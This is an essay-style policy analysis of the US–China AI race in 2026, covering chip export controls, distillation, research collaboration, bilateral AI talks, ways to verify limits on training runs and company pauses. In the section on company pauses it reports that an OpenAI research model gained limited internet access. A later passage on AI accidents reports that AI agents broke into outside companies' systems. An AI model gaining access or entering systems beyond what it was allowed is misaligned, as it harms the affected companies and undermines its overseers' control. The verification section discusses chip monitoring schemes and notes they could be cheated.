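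Congress may go further. On 3 December it was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, and members were seeking Trump's approval, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who said the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress half as fast. A company that had been keeping pace with the frontier would then fall another six months behind in the first year. The real effect would probably be smaller, since Moonshot could put more research into each release and the government may grant some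 licences.

### Distillation and theft

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions, collecting its answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. The developer does not need to know how the stronger model works. It still needs chips for training, but it avoids much of the trial and error that produced the good answers. Theft can be faster, since a stolen model works at once, but it soon becomes outdated. Stolen research ideas may stay useful longer because a developer can apply them to its own next model.

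American companies have recently become better at preventing distillation. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. According to The Business Times, it missed that date partly because of these safeguards, and the new limits on computing power could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did release GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If that is true, better engineering can make up for some of the loss of distillation.

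A slowdown in the United States would reveal how much Chinese developers depend on copying. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate "homegrown" ability, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, from ability derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. They argue that people who want American companies to slow down should ask what the gap would be after a slowdown.

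A simple example with partly invented numbers shows why. Suppose American models gain 14 points a year and Chinese developers would gain 6 on their own. Copying helps more when there is more to copy, so suppose it adds one point a year for every point in the gap. The gap then settles at 8 points, because 6 + 8 = 14. If American safeguards made copying half as effective, the gap would eventually grow to 16 points, because 6 + 16/2 = 14. If American developers then stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would need about 20 months to catch up, compared with 10 if the safeguards had never existed.

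In this example, the follower stays a fixed distance behind a much better-equipped leader, roughly as happened between 2023 and 2025. The example also suggests that preventing distillation would give American companies more room to slow down, even if it had little effect on today's rankings.

### Do the controls calm the race or sharpen it?

Supporters of export controls think the controls keep Chinese developers from catching up, which relieves the pressure on American developers to hurry. Critics think the controls push China to build its own chips and to treat AI as a contest with Washington. The two claims concern different periods, so both could be right.

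The controls have clearly limited China's compute. They keep Huawei's manufacturing partner from buying the machines it needs and have made fast memory scarce. They have had less effect on the ability of Chinese models, which was still close to the frontier almost four years after the first controls. Supporters can reply that the controls had many loopholes. The rule of 19 November closes an important one, but it cannot explain why Chinese models had dropped down the rankings by early December, because developers had already trained those models. The new tests and the safeguards against distillation are likelier causes. 钛媒体 suggests another, that American companies are increasingly using AI to improve their own AI.

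The controls have also helped Huawei by removing much of its competition. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes a company that can't make enough chips for its home market. Guaranteed customers give Huawei money and a reason to improve, though Beijing already wanted a domestic chip industry before the controls. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, Huawei will not catch up this decade. The United States is therefore getting a larger lead in compute now at the risk of a stronger and more independent competitor in the 2030s. That trade makes sense if the decisive years for AI come before 2030, but if they come ten years later, Washington may have used up its leverage too early.

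As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, selling H200s to China mostly adds to the country's chip supply, which weakens the critics' argument that such sales keep customers away from Huawei. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. By Epoch AI's figures, those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire output this year. But CFR overstates its case when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output.

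Controls that hold China back do not necessarily calm the race. After Kimi K3 appeared, Axios warned that tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories "just as China accelerates", so a Chinese model near the frontier seems to make regulation harder in Washington. A wider American lead might make Washington less afraid and reduce that pressure. But Edelman suspects that the controls may have strengthened economic nationalists in Beijing, which could make the Chinese government more determined to compete.

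### Is a close race or a wide lead more dangerous?

A close race is more dangerous if the main risk is that a hurried developer loses control of its AI. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leading team that knows its position takes more precautions when its lead is larger. But this assumes that the leader uses its lead to improve safety, which competition among the American companies could prevent.

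A wide lead is more dangerous than a narrow one if the main risk is war. A country a few months behind can expect to catch up, but Mueller warned that one years behind may attack first if it believes that advanced AI would be decisive even against a nuclear power. If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a source of economic growth, a wide American lead would be unwelcome, but they would have little reason to go to war over it. Too wide a lead would also leave nobody able to restrain the country or company that held it.

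The current American lead of nine months is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work, so it provides only part of the safety benefit of a long lead, and the attempt to extend it already alarms Beijing. A wider lead would be worth that alarm only if American developers had firm plans to use the time for safety and China had good reason to believe they would not use it for domination.

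## Research collaboration between the two countries

Joint research between American and Chinese scientists could ease an AI race, because scientists who work together learn what the other country can do, come to trust some of the people doing it, and may agree on which systems are dangerous. It could also intensify the race, because they share know-how that brings the two countries closer to parity.

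Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing spread a good deal of know-how between the two countries. Bill Gates set it up in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that let developers everywhere train much deeper neural networks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses the laboratory as its main example of cooperation between companies. Both countries clearly gained know-how, so it is hard to say which gained more.

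The calming effect of collaboration is uncertain. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a hypothetical AI race in which teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. DeepSeek's openly published model also alarmed Washington. Knowing about a rival's work is reassuring mainly when the rival is behind, uninterested in racing, or keeping a promise.

### The forecast for 2021

Forecasters have tried to predict how much of this collaboration would survive. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020) was a question on a forecasting platform that has since closed. It opened in October 2020 and drew 149 forecasts from 106 people before closing the following April. The last crowd forecast was:

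| Share of American AI papers with a Chinese co-author in 2021 | Crowd's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 4% | |
| 15% to 17% | 21% | Happened |
| Above 17%, up to 19% | 44% | |
| Above 19%, up to 21% | 25% | |
| Above 21% | 6% | |

A paper counted as American if at least one author worked at an organisation based in the United States, and as joint if it also had at least one author at an organisation based in China. A Chinese citizen working at Stanford therefore counted as an American author. The papers came from Dimensions, a large research database, and a computer model identified the ones about AI.

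The crowd's median forecast was a share of about 18 per cent, and it put a 75 per cent chance on a share above 17 per cent. It gave the correct band a 21 per cent chance, barely more than the 20 per cent that someone with no opinion would have given each of the five bands. Events with a 21 per cent chance should happen about one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence that the crowd forecasts badly.

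About one American AI paper in six had a Chinese co-author in 2021, which was less than most of the forecasters expected. ETO found that the number of joint AI papers still rose by about 3 per cent from 2020 to 2021, while joint papers in all fields fell by 5 per cent. The low share doesn't show that collaboration was shrinking, because the share can fall whenever American AI papers as a whole increase faster than joint ones. The pandemic had also kept researchers from travelling, so politics was not the only possible reason for the low share.

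### Before and after 2021

No consistent yearly series tracks the share of American AI papers with a Chinese co-author from before 2020 to the present, so the trend has to come from several measures, which are risky to combine because they define AI differently. The 2022 AI Index, as Andrews described it for Stanford, counted 9,660 joint papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. Boothby and Schneider's *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields* counted only 12,642 American AI papers of any kind in 2022. Dividing the first figure by the second would suggest that three-quarters of American AI papers had a Chinese co-author, but Boothby and Schneider found that only 39 per cent had a co-author from any foreign country.

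Measures that use one definition consistently suggest that joint work grew quickly until the late 2010s and has since declined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications and called 2017 to 2021 the period of peak collaboration, followed by "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. Marina Zhang told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019 and that the joint share had been declining. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) links a fall in international papers at the leading machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries.

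The decline began from a high level. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), which draws on the same database used to settle the forecast, reported that China was still the top foreign partner of American AI researchers in 2024. The best figures for a comparable share that year cover all of science. *Discovery* (2026), from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, found that 41 per cent of American articles had a foreign co-author and that 23 per cent of those had a Chinese one. About 9 per cent of all American articles therefore had a Chinese co-author. The share in AI is probably higher, given how much AI research China produces.

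Even the fall across all fields is less certain than many accounts imply. According to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, joint papers dropped from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022, but the NCSES figures imply about 55,000 in 2024. Either collaboration recovered or the counts cover different publications. Clarivate finds no recovery in US–China collaboration, but it counts only journal articles and reviews. Leaving out conference papers is a serious omission for AI, because researchers in the field publish much of their best work at conferences.

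### Politics or China's growth?

Chinese researchers would probably have needed American partners less even without American restrictions, the obvious explanation for the decline in collaboration. Boothby and Schneider found that the share of Chinese AI papers with a foreign co-author rose from 7 per cent in 2009 to 23 per cent in 2015, then fell to 16 per cent by 2022. The fall began before the main American restrictions, while Chinese researchers were gaining many more capable colleagues at home.

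China's growth also affects the most dramatic figures. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, covers 74 technologies and reports that collaboration between the two countries is drifting back towards its 2005 intensity. ASPI defines intensity as

I = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

where C is the amount of joint work and R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total research outputs. If China's output quadrupled while joint work and American output stayed the same, intensity would halve, even though nobody had stopped collaborating.

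*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares the number of joint AI papers with the number expected if countries kept their overall level of collaboration but chose partners at random. American and Chinese researchers worked together less than expected, and the gap widened from 2000 to 2021 even as the number of joint papers grew. The gap was therefore growing long before the US government saw AI as a race.

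Politics has still played a part, because the recent decline is specific to this pair of countries. The Quincy Institute finds that between 2017 and 2024 American co-authorship with the EU grew by 21 per cent and with India nearly doubled, while Clarivate finds that China's work with Britain and Germany recovered from a dip in 2022. Joint papers also fell most in sensitive fields. According to the Quincy Institute, those on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54 per cent over a decade, while joint work on genetics and earthquakes grew. Changing research interests may explain some of the decline. Joint work on topic modelling, an older way of sorting texts by subject, fell by 51 per cent, although few people would consider it a threat to national security.

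### Restrictions and suspicion

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to catch economic spies, but according to ASPI, the program mainly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. The department ended it in 2022, and Congress has been pushing to revive it. Since 2024, a House committee has treated co-authorship itself as a security threat.

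The two governments have had a science and technology agreement since 1979. They renewed it in December 2024 with requirements for reciprocity and data security, and a way to settle disputes. The Quincy Institute sees this as a framework for safer cooperation. ASPI emphasises that the new version is narrower and drops provisions that encouraged ties between institutions outside government. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the agreement kept an official channel open but gave universities less encouragement to use it.

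Researchers often avoid collaboration that the rules allow. An American computer science professor told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side", and Ren Mengye of New York University said that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Lifting a restriction might not end this caution.

A dispute in March 2026 showed how quickly suspicion can spread. On 23 March NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, published a handbook that linked to a broad list of institutions under American sanctions, including Chinese AI companies, and appeared to bar them all from submitting papers. Three days later the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential official body, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS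 Over Alleged Politicization*. Some researchers outside China protested too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) quotes a computer scientist in Singapore who refused to review papers.

On 27 March NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, and restored its usual policy, which excludes only people and organisations on a much narrower list. But CAST, which had withdrawn travel funding for Chinese scientists, did not reverse its response, and it still refuses to count papers at the 2026 conference when it assesses their work. A Chinese scientist who had helped oversee reviewing at an earlier NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers, for fear of seeming "politically incorrect". The mistake was corrected after four days, but it gave Chinese officials a lasting reason to build up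 their own conferences, much as in a security dilemma.

### People and publications

Researchers who move between countries take with them skills that are hard to learn from papers. For decades this mostly benefited the United States, but since 2018, according to the Quincy Institute, more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have gone there. The professor who spoke to The Wire China said it was now very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Visa limits may keep some spies out, but they also encourage talented people to build their careers at Chinese companies, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to preserve an American lead.

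China also depends less on people trained abroad. A Hoover Institution study of the 223 authors credited on five DeepSeek papers describes the company as an early warning that America's advantage in talent is shrinking. Chinese companies recruit in the United States as well. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, which has offices in California and Washington state, had a bilingual recruiting booth at NeurIPS in 2025.

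Frontier research depends less on co-authorship than these figures might suggest. Most joint papers come from universities, while companies develop the strongest models and keep many of their methods secret. American companies once published more freely. An open paper by Western researchers introduced the neural network design that nearly all of today's language models use. In 2025 Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor to NeurIPS. Google may be publishing less, but Tsinghua's growth could also explain the change. Some American companies still release models and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed, so a commentary in Asia Times oversimplifies when it contrasts the closed strategies of American companies with a more collaborative Chinese system.

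DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish both weights and detailed papers, so Americans can study how a leading Chinese model works. Chinese developers usually have to rely on distillation to learn from American models. Openness here helps Americans, whereas the old worry was that open American science mainly helps China. Washington therefore knows more about China's models than Beijing knows about America's, and Beijing's uncertainty could make it more fearful. The United States could reduce that fear by publishing more, but this would also help Chinese developers catch up.

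Ending joint research would probably slow progress in both countries. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found that joint papers had more influence. Strong researchers may attract foreign partners more easily, so collaboration itself might explain only part of the difference.

### Joint work on safety

According to Bucknall and colleagues, whose figures stop before 2023, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that position. But American researchers wrote most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

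Unofficial dialogues have become more important as governments have cooperated less. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes several. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 with funding from private foundations. They have also published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The glossary is modest but useful, because even the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous.

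The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human control and helping to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed AI that deceives people. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Andrew Yao attended. That year, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research.

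Li argues that this kind of cooperation has intensified while official cooperation has collapsed. The meetings have continued, but the evidence doesn't show that they have changed how anyone builds AI. Li also writes that the participants advise their governments, yet describes the Americans who attend such dialogues as largely separate from those who brief Congress. If the second description is right, a red line that scientists agree on in Beijing may never reach anyone in Washington who could enforce it. Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes it harder for Americans to tell whether they are hearing a scientist's opinion or an official position.

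### Which safety research could rivals share?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made them better behaved and much more useful. American officials may therefore worry that a shared safety method would strengthen Chinese AI, perhaps by more than it strengthened their own. Cooperation could also reveal national secrets or give a rival the chance to tamper with shared systems. Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas for these dangers:

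| Area | What rivals might share | Main security worries |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about computing power or training data | Inspectors could learn how a data centre protects itself; a hidden flaw could let one side cheat |
| Protocols | Standards for safety policies and for reporting accidents | Countries could push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Testing software or shared computers | The same tools could speed up ordinary AI development |
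| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Methods that bring out a model's full ability can also improve it; tests involving weapons may reveal secrets |

They judged verification and protocols the easiest to share. Protocols mostly record what every party already knows, and a verification method can confirm a claim without revealing much else. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, applied this principle by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Evaluations are harder to share because the techniques used to test a model can also improve products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers later built it into some of their products.

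This ranking compares the risks of sharing but not the benefits. Protocols may be safe to share partly because nobody learns anything new from them. A determined opponent of sharing could object to every row in the table, since more reliable AI is more useful to an army and nobody can be sure in advance which safety discoveries will improve capability. That objection is weaker for published work, which Chinese developers can already read without formal cooperation.

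Sharing safety methods could make racing more attractive. In the earlier two-country example, risks of catastrophe of 5 per cent with one racer and 8 per cent with two produced an assurance game, in which each country would hold back if it trusted the other. If shared research halved both risks, racing alone would be worth 7.25, more than the 6 that each country gets from joint restraint, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The research would still help if the countries were going to race anyway, raising each one's expected result from −3.4 to 0.8, but it would do harm if they had been about to hold back. Verification research does not have this drawback, because it makes a promise of restraint easier to check without making a race any safer.

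## Whether the two governments could agree to slow down

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has agreed to slow development, and a slowdown does not seem to be on the agenda of their talks. Even if both wanted one, each would need a way to check what the other was doing, and neither currently allows the access this would require.

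### From Lima to Washington

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They held no second round while Biden was in office.

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not legally binding and included no way to check compliance. It also required little of either government, because neither was known to want AI to make that decision. But it showed that the two leaders could agree on a specific limit for AI during a dispute over chips.

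Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and planned a second summit in Washington for September. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials at trade talks in New York. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)). This made agreement easier, but it withheld the concession Beijing would probably value most. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. China's commerce ministry later said that officials had held a first AI dialogue during the talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

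Trump's position was unclear. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, hours before he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Yet in the Chinese account of their talks, Trump called for more cooperation because AI "concerns the future of humanity". Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, notes that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so the first official version came from Beijing.

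The two governments' announcements of the result were nearly identical. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026" and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council announced the same channel and an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both announcements. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the talks are about AI far beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But *Urgent* (2026), a report of the agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used only "AI".

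The two governments disagree more seriously about who should make the rules. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump had rejected global controls at the UN six days earlier. A bilateral deal could avoid this dispute for a while, but a long slowdown would eventually have to include other countries.

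The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit between Trump and Xi produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This went further than the September announcements, which did not mention testing. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

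Two days later, a China Daily editorial accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports. The Commerce Department then announced its limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and they took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Bessent went much further the next day, announcing an agreement that people must be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but there is no mention of a military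 agreement (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

Bessent also described the agreement's scope in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that it covered "any military decisions" and that it covered major military operations. A drone that chose its own target in a battle ordered by a general would break the broader rule but not the narrower one. Until the governments publish a text, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons remains clearer, although it covers much less.

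It is uncertain whether officials held the dialogue in November. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, so a session may have taken place around the summit. But neither his remarks afterwards nor Xinhua's account mentions one. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for Caixin, still described the next round as planned for that month. If officials did meet, they had published no results by then. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI, as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows.

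The incident channel is similarly undefined. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Those details matter in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

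### What a slowdown agreement would contain

An agreement to slow down would need a limit that both sides could measure. The usual proposal is a cap on the computation used in a single training run, backed by rules on large data centres and advanced chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways of checking such rules by how much cooperation they require. A government can use satellites, customs records, informants and financial intelligence without the other's permission, but it needs permission to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI companies. Other methods rely on chips that could report their location or how their owners were using them.

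| Part of an agreement | How the other side could check it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | It mostly could not, unless the incident became public | Trust |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | By trying the methods on its own models | Trust that nothing important is missing |
| Human control of weapons | It could inspect procedures, but software can change quickly | Mostly trust |
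| A register of large data centres | Satellite images, power use, chip sales | Little access for large sites, more for hidden ones |
| A limit on training runs | Records from chips and developers | Access that neither side grants |
| Limits on chip production | Inspections of factories and a count of chips | Access that neither side grants |

Everything the two governments have announced since 2024 falls in the first three rows. Warnings are still useful. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. But the country giving the warning would have to admit a failure and might reveal what its models can do, so it would be tempted to stay silent or wait until it knew more.

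A limit on training runs would affect only the largest data centres, at least at first. Suppose the limit were 10^27 operations and each H100-equivalent did 400 trillion useful operations a second. SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, would reach the limit in 25 days. Huawei's site in Horinger, with 81,000, would need almost a year. A company with 750 H100s, roughly the threshold in the new American rule on remote access, would need more than a century. Inspectors could therefore ignore small users and concentrate on perhaps a few dozen sites.

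Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite images without China's help, but the range of its estimate was wide. The method can find a huge data centre but is too imprecise to enforce an exact limit. A secret site as large as Horinger would use about 170 megawatts, as much as 140,000 American homes. This demand would not necessarily reveal the site, since a large aluminium smelter can use several times as much. Satellites also can't show whether a known data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

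*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every large training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the record. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 10 per cent of a data centre's chips, and a snapshot from any of those chips would expose it, inspectors who checked 50 chips would miss it about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50). If the run used 1 per cent of the chips, they would miss it 61 per cent of the time, and they would need to check about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

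This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit also wants governments to track chips from the factory onwards. Tracking would have been easier to start before companies had bought millions of chips. Smuggling has left many Nvidia chips in China without a reliable record of who owns them. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust American monitoring software on Nvidia chips, and American officials would feel the same about Huawei's. Both sides would need to be able to examine the monitoring system, which might also help them find ways to cheat it.

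The limit would also need frequent revision. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the run that takes Horinger almost a year today would take 13 days three years from now. Regulators could lower the limit, but each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection. Newer training methods such as reinforcement learning would also be harder to detect, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which looks similar to ordinary use by customers, and developers can spread this work over several sites. A company could also obey a limit on training while running thousands of AI researchers on its existing chips to find better algorithms.

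An agreement could be useful even if some violations would go undetected. Violations matter most when they are large enough to change which country leads, and large violations are the easiest to detect. Verification would have to detect such a violation early enough for the other country to respond, which is harder if AI can go from ordinary to dangerous within weeks. The two governments could sensibly start with a register of large data centres, because each could check the other's declarations against its own satellite images before allowing any inspections.

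Inspections are politically unlikely now, but governments have dropped their opposition to inspections before. Soviet leaders resisted intrusive inspections for most of the Cold War, but under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles they let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile factory, while Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. Missiles were easier to count than training runs, however, and the inspectors did not need access to a private company's most valuable technology. AI companies would probably object to inspections as strongly as generals objected to the missile inspections.

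### Agreements in simulated races

Role-playing exercises give some idea of how people make these choices under pressure. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and decide over a series of turns how to spend their resources as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years.

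Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Races tended to destabilise the games, and theft through cyberattacks could quickly change who was ahead. The games seldom ended well unless players coordinated, despite starting with strong reasons to compete. Unexpected crises could also change a game's course dramatically.

These findings are consistent with the view that the two countries are in an assurance game. In the exercises, the problem was more often that an agreement broke down than that nobody wanted one. But the exercises are weak evidence about real governments. The designers decided how dangerous AI would be and how fast it would improve, and the players knew they were taking part in an exercise about AI risk. Someone who attends a workshop on AI catastrophe is probably more willing to compromise than a president whose voters want to beat China.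 The players also had nothing to lose, which could have made them more reckless.

### Pauses by companies

Companies can slow down without a treaty, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

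The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most important work at short notice. They were much too short to test whether it could stop for long without losing its lead. Eleven days is about 4 per cent of American developers' lead, recently estimated at nine months. OpenAI also stopped to fix its own problems and chose when to resume. A pause under an agreement with China would have to continue after the company thought it was ready to resume, and outsiders would have to confirm that it had stopped.

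OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in September that no amount of "American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That month Amodei announced what ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) calls a precautionary slowdown, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Other company leaders also supported a joint slowdown, under which none would need to fear losing customers to the others.

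Competing AI companies take a legal risk if they coordinate a slowdown. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law is strict about agreements between competitors to limit output, because cartels use them to raise prices. A company that pauses on its own does not have this problem. The plaintiffs' difficulty is proving that the leaders made an agreement, rather than merely expressing similar opinions in public.

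Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share test results. An agreement among companies to limit training is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, so it would be safer for Congress to impose the limit.

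The companies and the government therefore each hold the other responsible for slowing down. Bessent told CNBC in September that the laboratories were responsible for their own agents and could slow down whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. The companies reply that no company can slow down for long while its competitors keep going, and that the law may prevent them from stopping together. Both claims are partly right, but only the government can remove the legal obstacle or negotiate with Beijing.

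### What an accident could change

A serious AI accident would probably make some agreement more likely, especially if it harmed both countries and had an obvious cause. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet authorities said nothing publicly until Sweden had detected the radiation. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, but it only required them to give warnings, and countries kept running their reactors.

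Governments have so far responded to AI incidents as they did to Chernobyl. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The United States and China responded with an alert channel and talks about testing. In his Caixin essay, Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since warnings help only after something has gone wrong. An accident that killed many people might be enough to make them limit training as well.

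An AI accident could also make relations worse. If an AI system from one country damaged the other's banks or power grid, the victim might not believe it was an accident. Each government could conclude that it needed better AI to defend itself, as Bessent did when he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. A working alert channel would matter most in this situation, so the governments should agree on its rules before they need it.

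### A ban at home

A ban in one country would have less predictable effects. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterms, but Trump could still veto such a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

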